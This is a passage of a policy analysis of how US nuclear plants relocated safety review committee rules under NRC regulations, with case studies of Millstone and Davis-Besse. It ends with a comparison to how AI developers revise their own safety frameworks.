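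The exception for reorganizations is harder to interpret because its text does not make clear whether a review committee performs a quality assurance function. In explaining the exception, the NRC stressed independence in auditing, inspection and procurement, and did not mention review committees. If a committee does perform such a function, the condition on independence should protect the rule that keeps operating managers in the minority. Otherwise, a licensee could argue that it may shrink the committee as it likes, provided that it leaves the quality assurance department alone. The NRC could reply that committee review became one of the program's functions when the licensee moved it there, which is the more sensible reading.

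### The second rule and its end

The staff intended the 1999 rule as immediate relief and planned a broader one later. Licensees could have kept the existing 50.54(a) or adopted the new system. Under the new system, a company could have made any change without approval if it concluded that its revised program satisfied Appendix B, conformed to other relevant regulations, and continued to carry out any operational safety functions relocated from the technical specifications. Travers gave safety review committees as the example of such a function.

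The condition on relocated functions would have filled a gap, because a company that measured its changes only against Appendix B could have abolished its review committees. The staff evidently realized this, and they wrote the committees into the plan even though they had accepted the institute's view that one test should apply to the whole program.

The second rule would have made it harder to justify abolishing a committee but easier to weaken one. A licensee that halved the number of meetings or cut the quorum would still have had a committee, and could have concluded that the function continued. Under the existing rule, both changes counted as reductions in commitment.

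In return for this freedom, licensees would have had to monitor their programs' performance with indicators tracked over time. The Commission liked the idea and wanted flexibility where a licensee could confirm adequate performance by objective measurement. Such measurement looks difficult for the same reason that the 50.59 test failed. A plant can run well for years with a poor committee, and a good committee may find more problems and so make the figures look worse, though a program's results may still be easier to observe than to predict. The staff hoped to draw on a professional society's study of how to measure quality assurance, and on the equipment monitoring that plants already did under another regulation.

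On June 7, 2000, the NRC held a workshop on how the 1999 rule was working and whether licensees needed another rule. Participants said that the 1999 rule had already reduced their burden considerably. Anthony Pietrangelo, the institute's director of licensing, wrote on August 15 that a separate rule was unnecessary and that the institute saw no need to pursue the 50.59 test. He explained that quality assurance was being handled in a different NRC project, which was meant to match special requirements for equipment to its importance for risk. He also wanted any further changes to 50.54(a) to wait until the NRC had put its revised reactor oversight system into effect.

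The commissioners all agreed to close the rulemaking. Vietti-Cook (2000) recorded the decision on November 17 in *Closure of 10 CFR 50.54(a) Rulemaking*, and the NRC (2000) announced it on December 6 in *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs; Withdrawal of Remaining Issues*. The institute had spent five years on the petition but gave up its central request after little more than a year with the six exceptions. This suggests that titles, charts and duplicated text had caused much of the trouble.

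By dropping the second rule, the NRC kept licensees from gaining general authority to weaken the committees without approval, but it also gave up the only proposal in the proceeding that would have required relocated committees to continue. In 1999, a commenter had asked the NRC to clarify what a licensee must submit when it wants to reduce a commitment. The agency had promised to consider this while it wrote the second rule, so this smaller matter was dropped as well.

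### An application of the rule texts: halving the offsite committee's meetings

A hypothetical case, based on the text of the rules, shows how much the choice of test mattered. Suppose a licensee's offsite committee must meet at least twice a year. Its members are busy executives and paid consultants, and the company wants to require only one meeting a year.

If the rule is in the technical specifications, the company has to apply for a license amendment to change it, with notice to the state and the public. The committee keeps meeting twice a year until the NRC staff decide that one meeting is enough, however long that takes.

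Suppose instead that the company has moved the rule to its quality assurance program and wants to cut the required meetings from two to one before 1999. This is clearly a reduction in commitment, whereas the disputes the institute complained of are more likely to be over commitments without numbers. Because it is a reduction, the company must ask the NRC for approval, and a reviewer who wanted to refuse would have to rely on the endorsed standard or the staff's review plan. If the 60-day clause already applied, the company could also go ahead after 60 days without an answer. The public would receive no notice in either case.

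After April 1999 the result is usually the same, since none of the six exceptions specifically covers meeting schedules. The result changes if the NRC has already approved yearly meetings at another plant in a safety evaluation. That plant might have full-time reviewers who do most of the committee's work between meetings. A company with similar reviewers could then adopt the yearly schedule at once and mention it in its next periodic report. A company without them should not do so, but the company itself would decide whether it qualified. A newer NRC-approved standard that allowed yearly meetings would have the same effect.

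Under the institute's test, the company would check the three conditions for an unreviewed safety question, one of which is that the change might make an accident more likely or more severe. "Might" could be read strictly, because nobody can prove that a missed meeting will never contribute to an accident. The change would then need a license amendment, with an opportunity for a hearing, which is more than 50.54(a) required. But that reading would send almost every cut in quality assurance to the NRC, the opposite of what the institute had petitioned for. In practice, the company would almost certainly find that none of the three conditions was met, hold one meeting a year, and send the NRC a brief description with its annual report or the next update of its safety analysis report. It could later halve the meetings again, to one every two years, on the same grounds.

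## What became of the committee rules after 1999

After 1999, companies that ran several reactors replaced each plant's quality assurance program with a single program for all of them. A committee rule that had been moved out of one plant's license in the 1990s might then have to match the rule at a plant in another state. The NRC's guidance on independent review also changed during those years, and in 2025 the agency began to rewrite the regulations on which it is based.

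### Company-wide programs

Nuclear Management Company, which ran plants for several Midwestern utilities, sent the NRC a common quality assurance program on October 31, 2003. It was a topical report, which the NRC reviews once and several plants can then cite. It covered eight reactors at six plants: Duane Arnold in Iowa, Kewaunee and Point Beach in Wisconsin, Monticello and Prairie Island in Minnesota, and Palisades in Michigan. The NRC's *Approval of Nuclear Management Company Quality Assurance Topical Report* (2005) came almost 17 months later, on March 24, 2005.

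The company filed under the paragraph of 10 CFR 50.54(a) that covers reductions in commitment, as one would expect when programs merge. If one plant's committee has to meet four times a year and another's only twice, a single rule must either add meetings at the second plant or drop them at the first. A company can avoid reductions by adopting the strictest version of each rule for all its plants, but then merging the programs adds work.

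The 60-day clause seems to have mattered less here than its wording suggests. Under it, the program would have counted as accepted on December 30, 2003. But the NRC was still sending questions in August 2004, and the company supplemented its request four times between July and December 2004. Both sides behaved as though the program had not taken effect by default. This case is weak evidence about small changes, because a change to one plant's quorum would attract much less attention than a program for eight reactors.

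The four supplements also suggest why formal refusals are hard to find. When reviewers object to part of a request, a company can revise or drop that part, and the NRC's final letter then approves what is left. Similarly, Duquesne Light withdrew two of its requests for Beaver Valley in 1995 before the NRC ruled on the rest. Counting refusals would therefore make the NRC look more permissive than it was.

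By 2008, the owners of the six plants under Nuclear Management Company's program had sold four of them to larger companies, and the other two were back under their owner's direct control. A buyer normally wants its new plant to follow the program it uses elsewhere, so a sale could change the committee rules again. One of the 1999 exceptions let the buyer adopt some of its own NRC-approved arrangements at the new plant without asking the NRC first, if the reasons for the original approval applied there too.

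Merging programs did not always remove rules specific to one plant. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group ran five reactors, at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and at Nine Mile Point and Ginna in New York. Revision 7 of its *Quality Assurance Topical Report* has an appendix on the review functions of the onsite committee, the offsite board and an independent safety engineering group. Only one of the five, Nine Mile Point 2, received its operating license after the Three Mile Island accident, so the rules on the engineering group probably applied only there. At Fermi 2, by contrast, the 2024 program no longer included such a group.

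Constellation Energy Nuclear Group already had this appendix in revision 3, with the same title and page numbers. The company evidently made no large cut to it over the next four revisions, but it could have reduced the quorum or allowed more time between meetings without changing the page numbers.

The appendix is separate from the report's chapter on assessment, which covers checks of quality and performance. A company that wanted more freedom under the 1999 exception for reorganizations could cite that separation as a sign that committee review is not a quality assurance function.

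Southern Nuclear also has a single quality assurance report for its older reactors, at Hatch and Vogtle in Georgia and Farley in Alabama. The NRC lists its safety evaluation of a change to that report among its reviews under section 17.5 of its Standard Review Plan, the manual its staff use to judge applications. It wrote section 17.5 mainly for companies that wanted to build new reactors, so guidance for new plants had begun to influence programs at old ones.

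Together these three programs covered 19 reactors, nearly a fifth of the American fleet at the time, but they are limited evidence about other plants because they reflect the decisions of only three companies. All three companies ran several reactors, and such companies have more people to write a program and argue with the NRC about it than the owner of a single plant. They may have weakened their committees less than other licensees did, or been better at getting reductions approved.

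To find out whether committees became weaker across the country, a researcher would need each plant's quorum, meeting schedule and list of review subjects, both at the time of relocation and now. The researcher would also need to know which changes the NRC had approved and which the company had made on its own. The periodic reports under 50.54(a) should list the changes companies made on their own, but if they resemble Boston Edison's 1984 report, they give each change only a sentence or two. Even a complete set of texts would show only what companies had promised. A company that promised two committee meetings a year may hold six, and even a committee that meets monthly may rarely question anything.

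### The minimum in NRC guidance

In June 2013, the NRC replaced the 1978 revision of Regulatory Guide 1.33 with a third revision, which endorsed the 2012 edition of the American Nuclear Society's standard, the successor to ANSI N18.7. Licensees could now commit to an endorsed text written after the Three Mile Island accident, which had happened 34 years earlier. A plant whose program cites the 1976 edition can keep it, so the minimum still depends on which edition a company has chosen. Under another of the 1999 exceptions, a licensee can generally adopt the newer edition without prior approval, even if it had deleted its own committee rules as duplicates of the older one.

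The American Nuclear Society cautions that its 2012 text may not reflect recent industry work on risk-informed decisions or on a graded approach, which applies more control where more is at stake. It advises users to consider both, but neither helps much with a committee, because nobody can calculate its effect on risk.

Section 17.5 of the Standard Review Plan, which dates from 2007, calls for independent review of a plant's operation but lets an applicant choose between a standing committee and one or more departments that do the same work. N18.7 and the NRC's 1992 model specifications had already allowed alternatives to a committee.

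The programs that applicants wrote to satisfy section 17.5 typically described a committee of at least five people who reported to someone above the plant manager. Fewer than half the members could come from the plant's operating organization. After the first period of operation, the committee had to meet at least once a year.

The rule on independence stayed much the same as in the old licenses, but the NRC accepted one committee meeting a year at new plants instead of the usual two. An existing licensee that wants to halve its committee's meetings may be able to cite this as a precedent. The NRC could accept the lower minimum at new plants without deciding that any operating plant needed fewer meetings.

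Requiring only one meeting a year can be reasonable, because full-time staff can review documents as they arrive and leave only the difficult questions for the committee, and members who live far away can discuss urgent matters by telephone. But a committee that meets in January may not look at a February event until the following winter unless someone calls a special meeting. The people most likely to see a need for one work at the plant, and the committee exists partly to notice what they have missed.

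### The regulations in late 2026

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to review and rewrite its regulations and issue final rules within 18 months. The proposals that matter most for review committees are in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a proposal of more than 550 pages that the agency unveiled on July 1, 2026. The NRC expects it to save the agency and the industry a total of $1.86 billion. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), the proposal appeared in the *Federal Register* on July 16, and the public could comment until August 31.

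The July proposal was still not final at the end of October. That month the NRC adopted a different rule, which lets applicants for commercial reactors rely on the Department of Energy's or the Department of War's safety reviews of demonstration reactors. On October 28, gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, called it the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had finalized under the order. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) had already marked a few other rules as complete by September 1, including one on the agency's rules of practice and procedure.

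The table separates the rules in force in the autumn of 2026 from the July proposal.

| Provision | In force | Proposed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.36, technical specifications | Administrative controls still include "review and audit" | Not mentioned in the NRC's summary of major provisions |
| 10 CFR 50.54(a), changes to quality assurance programs | Reductions in commitment need NRC approval, subject to the 1999 exceptions | A separate paragraph for plants that use the new Appendix T |
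| Appendix B, quality assurance criteria | 18 criteria, none of which requires a standing review committee | Stays, with Appendix T as an alternative for some new plants |
| 10 CFR 50.59, changes to the plant | A change needs a license amendment if, among other conditions, it causes more than a minimal increase in certain accident risks | Licensees could use calculated risk to show that an increase is minimal |

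The main legal controls on the committee rules at existing plants were therefore the same as in 1999. The NRC's summary of the July proposal does not settle what the words "review and audit" in 50.36 still require, a question the Commission had left open in 1995.

### Appendix T

The NRC proposes Appendix T as a voluntary alternative to Appendix B. The agency said commenters had called Appendix B inflexible and outdated, with no substantive revision since 1970. They had also complained that suppliers outside the nuclear industry did not know it and that it did not match international standards. These complaints are mostly about design, purchasing and manufacturing. As in the 1990s, the people who wanted quality assurance rules changed were not thinking much about review committees.

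Only applicants for new plants could use Appendix T, and they would have to meet three conditions:

- The plant must be an "nth-of-a-kind" plant, a later copy of a design that someone has already built and operated at commercial scale, and the application must name the first plant.
- Any departures from the first plant must leave the classification, design, manufacture, construction and operation of its equipment unchanged.
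- The application must include the procedures for carrying out the new quality assurance requirements.

A company that wanted to build another AP1000, the Westinghouse design now running in Georgia and China, could probably meet the first condition. Beaver Valley and Fermi 2 could not switch to Appendix T, because they are already licensed.

Appendix T has 11 general criteria, two of which concern assessment. One would have managers assess whether the quality assurance program was still effective. The other would have technically qualified people independently assess each part of the program, with enough authority and "freedom from their management" to do so. This strong statement of independence resembles the reason for having an offsite committee. But these people would assess the quality assurance program, whereas an offsite committee also examines how the plant is running. A company could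 satisfy both criteria with a good audit department and no review committee.

Choosing an industry standard would not fill this gap. An applicant would have to select NQA-1, the mechanical engineers' quality assurance standard, or another suitable standard, and add anything Appendix T requires that the standard lacks. NQA-1 does not set out how a plant's review committees should work, and because Appendix T does not require committees, the applicant would not have to add them. Independent review would then depend on other NRC guidance and on how firmly reviewers insisted on it.

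Under Appendix T, a licensee would have to get the NRC's approval before changing its program. In its explanation, the NRC makes no exception for changes that leave every commitment intact. Read literally, the rule would require approval for a new job title, as the old technical specifications often did. For these plants, the NRC would withdraw both the freedom it allowed in 1983 and the exceptions it added in 1999.

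The NRC does not explain why a streamlined program needs tighter control. It may be relying on the document more. The agency expects that Appendix T could remove the need for it to oversee some suppliers, because it would already have checked the design and manufacturing methods at the first plant. With fewer inspections, it would have more reason to insist that an approved program stay unchanged. The drafters also may not have intended to cover trivial changes, in which case the final text may be narrower.

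Committee rules placed in an Appendix T program would be better protected from later changes than at any time since such rules began to leave licenses. A company would need the NRC's approval in advance even to change monthly meetings to "periodic" ones. Judging by the NRC's explanation, the public would still not get the notice and opportunity for a hearing that came with a license amendment.

But strict control of changes, like the reduction-in-commitment test, gives a company a reason to promise little, so it might leave its committees out of the program. The NRC could prevent this by refusing to approve a program without independent review of operations. Its best chance to do so would be at the first approval, because afterward the company would be following its approved program even if the program didn't mention a committee.

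Under another part of the proposal, a company applying for a license to manufacture reactors in a factory could ask the NRC to approve operating programs at the same time. The plants' later owners could adopt those programs, write their own or combine the two. The NRC has usually counted quality assurance during operation as one such program, so a manufacturer could end up writing the committee rules for dozens of plants it would never run. A good standard text would save small owners a lot of work, but the manufacturer would have a commercial interest in keeping the reactor's staff small.

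### More decisions for the committees to check

The proposed changes to 50.59 could affect committees at existing plants more than Appendix T would. Under the current test, a licensee needs a license amendment if a change to the plant would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an analyzed accident or of an equipment malfunction. The NRC wants to let licensees use numerical risk results to show that an increase is minimal. It also wants to let them make some changes to their safety analysis methods without the NRC review now required, if they have an acceptable program for testing the models and estimating their uncertainty.

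Both proposals would leave more decisions to the licensee, so the review committees would have more to check. Committee members would more often have to judge a risk model and ask what it leaves out, instead of relying on their experience with the equipment. A committee made up mainly of former plant managers might do this badly.

The Commission's interim policy of 1987 had relied on groups of supervisors to review changes under 50.59. The 2026 condition is about models. That makes sense for the risk it addresses, since an untested computer code can mislead even an experienced committee. But it does not by itself ensure that someone outside the department that ran the code will ask whether the change is a good idea. At most plants, that would depend on the committee rules that licensees moved into the quality assurance program.

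The NRC proposed a second large revision in September 2026. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists ten main changes, none of which mentions quality assurance programs or technical specifications. Two could still matter for the committees. One would reduce routine reporting, and the NRC learns about many changes to committee rules only from routine reports. The list does not specify which reports would be reduced. If the final rule included those under 50.54(a), a licensee's mistaken decision that it was not reducing a commitment might go undetected until an inspector happened to compare the old program with the new one.

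The NRC also proposed to update how it imposes new requirements on existing plants. At present it must usually show that a new requirement would substantially increase safety and that the benefit would justify the cost, though there are exceptions, such as requirements necessary for adequate protection of the public. If the NRC wanted to make standing committees compulsory again, it would find the usual test hard to pass, because its staff conceded in 1998 that they could not measure what any quality assurance control adds to safety. The NRC did not need that evidence to let plants move the committee rules out of their licenses.

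## Millstone and Davis-Besse: did control by the licensee weaken safety?

Opponents of relocation feared that companies would neglect requirements that were no longer in the license. Events at two plants offer a partial test. The owner of Millstone Unit 1 in Connecticut repeatedly refueled its reactor in a way that did not match the plant's safety analysis report. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking cooling water had corroded a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. By then, Davis-Besse's committee rules were almost certainly no longer in its license.

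A failure at such a plant can have any of three causes:

- **A weakened rule.** The company lowers a committee's quorum, for example, and the people who would have objected are no longer in the room.
- **An ignored rule.** The text still calls for monthly meetings, but the committee meets twice a year.
- **A passive committee.** It meets on time with a full quorum, keeps good minutes, and never challenges management.

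Only a weakened rule is direct evidence against relocation, because relocation changed who had to agree before a company could weaken a rule. Relocation might also encourage companies to ignore rules, if managers and inspectors take the license more seriously than other documents. Millstone provides some evidence on whether this happens. A passive committee is likely to stay passive wherever its rules are written.

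### Refueling at Millstone Unit 1

During refueling, operators at Millstone Unit 1 moved the whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool, a deep basin of water that cools and shields used fuel. The plant's final safety analysis report was based on operators normally moving only part of the core, as were the analyses that the owner, Northeast Utilities, had sent the NRC to support an earlier license amendment. A full core gives off more heat than part of one, so the company was relying on calculations that did not cover what it was doing.

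Northeast Utilities reported the problem itself in October 1993. Thompson (1997) told the commissioners in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* that NRC inspectors followed it up in several reports between April 1994 and September 1995. By July 1995 the company had applied for a license amendment to make moving the full core its normal practice.

On August 21, 1995, the NRC received a petition to shut the reactor down. The agency's inspector general then investigated. On December 13, the NRC ordered the company to state under oath how it would comply with its license, the regulations and the safety analysis report in future, as the agency explained in a notice to other licensees (NRC, 1996). In January 1996, the NRC put the Millstone reactors on its watch list of problem plants (NRC, 1997).

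Northeast Utilities finished its own investigation that February. It found that the safety analysis report had contained errors and omissions from the start, and that employees did not fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents were related. It also found that the company's procedure for keeping the report accurate would have failed even if everyone had followed it precisely.

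The finding about the procedure is the most troubling because a defective procedure can affect every document it governs, whereas careless employees might be a problem in only one department. The investigators warned that the same conditions might exist at Millstone's other two reactors and at Haddam Neck, another of the company's plants.

Of the three causes, an ignored rule fits Millstone best. Northeast Utilities carried out full-core refueling without first revising the safety analysis report to permit it. The test in 10 CFR 50.59 for changes to the plant could not prevent this, because a company applies it only after recognizing that it is making a change. The controls on quality assurance programs have the same limitation. If a committee starts meeting quarterly instead of monthly and nobody revises the program's text, the company never has to ask whether it has reduced a commitment.

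Millstone is also only indirect evidence about relocation. Technical specifications generally contained no limits on spent fuel pool cooling, so they had probably never included the refueling assumptions. The case shows what can happen to a requirement in a licensee-controlled document, but it does not show that relocation caused the problem.

### Whether a license rule would have worked better

The NRC staff thought a rule in the technical specifications might have prevented the problem. If the specifications had limited the heat load in the pool to what its cooling system could remove, Thompson reported, "the design-basis considerations would have been preserved". This is the best evidence from Millstone for keeping requirements in the license. The staff reasoned that operators use the specifications every day and inspectors check them continually, which is why most of the violations the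 NRC cited were violations of technical specifications.

The NRC had no comparable routine for the promises that companies made to get a particular license amendment. Its inspectors did not expressly check the assumptions in a company's analysis or the information in the staff's own safety evaluation. Some of the refueling assumptions at Millstone were of this kind. The company had submitted them to the NRC in a formal license proceeding but did not follow them.

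Companies could also overlook requirements in the license itself. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC limited control room operators to eight-hour shifts, through a license condition at some plants and through the technical specifications at others. Much of the industry later changed to 12-hour shifts, and most plants had the limits revised or deleted. A few companies forgot about their license conditions and violated them. The NRC staff found no harm to safety, but the example suggests that regular use and inspection do more to keep companies following a rule than its legal status does.

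The loss from moving the committee rules is hard to judge. Inspectors had an obvious reason to know the rules because they were in the technical specifications. But operators don't consult the offsite committee's quorum to run the reactor, and no alarm sounds when the committee misses a meeting. The rules probably received less day-to-day attention than a pressure limit but more than an old license condition about shifts.

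### The lessons-learned reports of 1996 and 1997

In November 1995 the NRC's chairman asked the staff whether better oversight would have caught Millstone's problem earlier. A staff task group reported in September 1996, and Thompson, the agency's acting executive director, sent the commissioners a second report on the policy questions in February 1997.

The group concluded that some licensees and some NRC staff did not clearly understand which documents made up a plant's licensing basis, the full set of requirements and commitments under which it operates. They had trouble finding those documents and did not always use them properly when reviewing changes. Some information the NRC had relied on in its decisions was in documents that a licensee could change without following any regulation.

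Committee rules moved into quality assurance programs were better protected than the ordinary written commitments that companies make in letters to the NRC. Thompson distinguished between the two. Quality assurance programs have their own rule on changes, while no regulation controlled how companies changed ordinary commitments. A company that promised in a letter to add an outside expert to its offsite committee could drop the expert more easily than one that had put the promise in its quality assurance program.

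But the safety analysis report also had its own rules on changes and updates, and they had not kept Millstone's report accurate. The NRC's supervision was part of the problem. According to Thompson, the task group found that NRC staff generally did not review the periodic reports in which companies described plant changes and updated their safety analysis reports. Instead, the agency relied on checking samples of the companies' decisions.

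This weakens one of the assurances behind relocation, that the NRC would learn of changes afterwards. Where the quality assurance program was part of the safety analysis report, as at Fermi 2, a change to a committee's rules could easily arrive in an update that nobody at the NRC read closely. The task group did not separately examine reports on quality assurance changes, and project managers may have read those more carefully.

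Taylor informed the chairman in *Final Safety Analysis Report Inspection Results and Planned Improvements* that the NRC had told its regional offices in January 1996 to check more of each safety analysis report during routine inspections, to find out how common Millstone's problem was. In about three months, inspectors found hundreds of discrepancies between plants and their reports. Most mattered little for safety, but several were connected with problems serious enough for the NRC to take stronger enforcement action. A separate survey of every reactor site found that a few plants might also have refueled in ways that did not match their reports.

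These results support a modest version of the opponents' fear. Companies often failed to keep licensee-controlled documents accurate, but most of the errors were minor. The serious errors were concentrated at badly run plants such as those of Northeast Utilities, where a special inspection team found significant problems. Relocation may therefore have carried little risk at a well-run plant and considerably more at a plant whose managers were already neglecting their documents, although the NRC offered it to both on the same terms.

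The staff recommended that companies mark new commitments clearly in their letters and follow a voluntary industry guideline for changing them. The NRC would build a system to track commitments and carry out 12 design inspections a year, at an annual cost of $4.5 million. The staff did not propose moving anything back into licenses, and they deferred the stronger measures, including binding controls on commitments that no regulation covered. They doubted that most of these measures would pass the NRC's usual test for new requirements on existing plants.

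Outsiders judged the agency more harshly. In May 1997 the General Accounting Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, criticized the NRC for past cases in which it had not enforced its rules aggressively or made companies fix problems promptly. Senator Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut, who had requested the report, described it at a July 1998 hearing, published in the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight* (1999). All four of his state's nuclear plants had been shut down at once during what he called a three-year nightmare. Lieberman also praised the NRC's recent work and said people in Connecticut had until then feared too little regulation.

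In 1995 the Commission said that relocation would not hurt its ability to act on significant safety issues. In December 1997 it proposed $2.1 million in penalties against Millstone's operator (NRC, *EA-96-034*, 1997). The penalties covered many inspections at all three reactors, so they are weak evidence about any one requirement. They show that the agency could punish a company severely once it had found problems, but it had been slow to pursue a problem at Millstone that the company itself had reported.

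### Audits of how licensees managed their commitments

Before the Millstone investigations began, the NRC had looked at how companies managed their commitments. In November 1991 the Commission asked companies to volunteer for a trial in which they would compile all the documents in their licensing basis. None volunteered, so the staff audited 14 plants. The staff found the companies' methods for keeping and retrieving the documents acceptable, as long as the companies addressed certain weak points and the NRC continued to press for improvements. The staff recommended that the Commission not require companies to compile the documents.

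The staff's main concern was that no controlled procedure governed changes to companies' commitments outside the safety analysis report. They also found that the safety analysis reports omitted most of the commitments companies had made since licensing, in response to NRC letters, violations and equipment failures.

After the Regulatory Review Group complained in 1993 that nobody had defined "commitment", the NRC staff audited seven plants to see how they identified, tracked, carried out and changed their commitments. All seven had ways to manage commitments and control changes, although they did not have to report changes to commitments outside the license and the safety analysis report. Neither the companies nor the NRC staff clearly understood when a company could change a commitment without consulting the agency. The staff still concluded that the companies' cautious procedures and the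 NRC's oversight would keep plants acceptably safe.

Twenty-one plant audits are limited evidence about an industry with about 110 reactors, and they dealt mainly with companies' procedures. Millstone shows why that focus is a limitation, since its procedure would have failed even if employees had followed it. In 1996, inspectors who compared reports with actual plants found hundreds of discrepancies within months. An audit of committee rules would similarly need to compare the quality assurance program's requirements with the committee's attendance lists and minutes.

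### The location of Davis-Besse's committee rules

Davis-Besse should be the more direct test because its licensee did move committee rules. On February 14, 2000, the NRC approved an amendment that moved the plant's audit and records rules to the quality assurance manual of the licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC). That amendment left the rules on the two committees in the license, including the onsite committee's quorum and meeting schedule.

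The NRC's evaluation could mislead a reader about what this amendment changed. In *Issuance of Amendment*, Pickett (2000) described the benefits of relocating "the specific requirements of the onsite and offsite review committees", but this amendment did not relocate them. The passage looks like standard text left over from the 1996 model evaluation, because Pickett also repeated that document's misprinted page number for the 1995 rule.

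The NRC seems to have removed the committee rules from the license soon afterwards. In the license pages attached to *License Amendment Application to Revise Administrative Controls* (Bezilla, 2005), both committees' sections are marked as deleted, and the latest amendment listed for the page containing them is number 236. Amendment 235 dates from February 2000, and the NRC had reached number 253 by December 2002, so it very probably removed the rules in 2000 or not long after.

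When workers found the cavity in 2002, the detailed committee rules were almost certainly outside the license and probably in the quality assurance manual. According to FENOC's *License Amendment Application to Revise Station Review Board Name* (2002), the manual committed the company to ANSI N18.7, with some clarifications, and that standard covers the onsite committee's responsibilities.

The license still gave the committees a few duties. The onsite committee had to review reports on violations of the reactor's safety limits, and the company had to notify the offsite committee of such a violation within 24 hours. FENOC could now have cut the onsite committee's quorum without a license amendment, but it needed one to rename the committee because the license still named it. It applied in December 2002, and the approval came more than nine months later (Lyon, 2003, *Davis-Besse Nuclear Power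 Station, Unit 1*).

In March 2004 the NRC's letter *EA-03-214* (2004) allowed the plant to restart. A year later, Bezilla asked the agency on FENOC's behalf to remove these last duties from the license as well, arguing that they were duplicates, covered by other regulations, or unnecessary. The company evidently did not see the corrosion as a reason to keep committee duties in the license, but its opinion is weak evidence because it had an interest in filing fewer amendments.

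### Relocation as a possible cause at Davis-Besse

To connect relocation with the corrosion, one would have to show that a committee rule became weaker after it moved. A common quality assurance manual for FENOC's plants could have weakened such a rule. FENOC asked the NRC to approve the manual in a December 2000 letter and hoped for an answer by the end of March 2001. Apparently during this review, the NRC asked whether a new corporate oversight group would carry out the independent review described in N18.7, and to whom the group would report.

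The NRC reviewers' sensible questions suggest that 10 CFR 50.54(a) worked at least partly as intended, since the reviewers were still examining independent review after the rules had moved. But the questions do not show whether the final manual required less of the offsite committee than the old license had.

The timing limits how much the relocation could explain. Boric acid takes years to eat that far into a reactor head, and both committees were still working under license rules in February 2000, about two years before the damage was discovered. If the committees missed signs of the leak before then, they did so despite the license rules.

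FENOC conducted several root cause evaluations after the discovery, and in 2005 the NRC fined the company $5.45 million for violations related to the corrosion. The license amendments and applications do not show whether any investigation blamed where the committee rules were kept or a change to them. To blame either one, investigators would need to identify a rule that became weaker after early 2000 and a warning that the committee would probably have caught under the old version. If the committees had kept the same duties and simply accepted what plant managers told them about the acid, moving the rules back into the license would not have helped.

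## How AI developers revise their own safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI systems write their own safety rules and decide when to change them. They publish these rules as safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in May 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks, and some revisions weakened or removed commitments.

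A nuclear licensee normally needs the NRC's approval to reduce a commitment about its review committees, but an AI developer can revise its safety framework without a regulator's consent. The checks on a bad revision are the company's own procedures, publicity, and a few recent legal duties.

### Who decides on a change

Anthropic's procedure is the most definite of the three. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects most of the board but has no veto over the policy. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog.

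Anthropic (2026) keeps every earlier version of its safety framework in a public revision log, and four of the later ones include a marked-up comparison with the previous text. The February 2026 rewrite, which changed the most, has no such comparison, though one might have been unreadable.

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of OpenAI's two frameworks, is the company's own policy on severe risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to it and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The framework's paragraph on updates requires a review at least once a year but does not require public notice of changes.

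The advisory group closely resembles a nuclear plant's onsite review committee. Management appoints its members, and they advise management. Unlike Fermi 2's rules, OpenAI's framework does not require the group to report disagreements with management to anyone higher, and the company's leaders may decide without involving the group. However, the group does review changes to the document that contains its own rules, which Fermi 2's committees no longer have an express duty to do.

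OpenAI published its other document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The legal department oversees updates. Material updates go to the board's safety committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

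The Head of Preparedness is one of the people who may propose changes to the legal framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework dates from September 2025, and Google may have revised it since. It calls for an update at least once a year, or sooner if Google has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company is not following it. The framework is much less specific than Anthropic's policy about who must approve a change.

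### Anthropic's pledge not to go ahead

Until 2026, Anthropic's policy included a promise to stop if the company could not make a model safe enough, regardless of what other developers did. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable.

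Version 3.0, of February 24, 2026, replaced it with two lists: the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do, and its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

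Anthropic gave competition as its reason for revising its safety framework. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, raises the main objection, which is that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. GovAI also noted that the new safety reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that Anthropic could always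 revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

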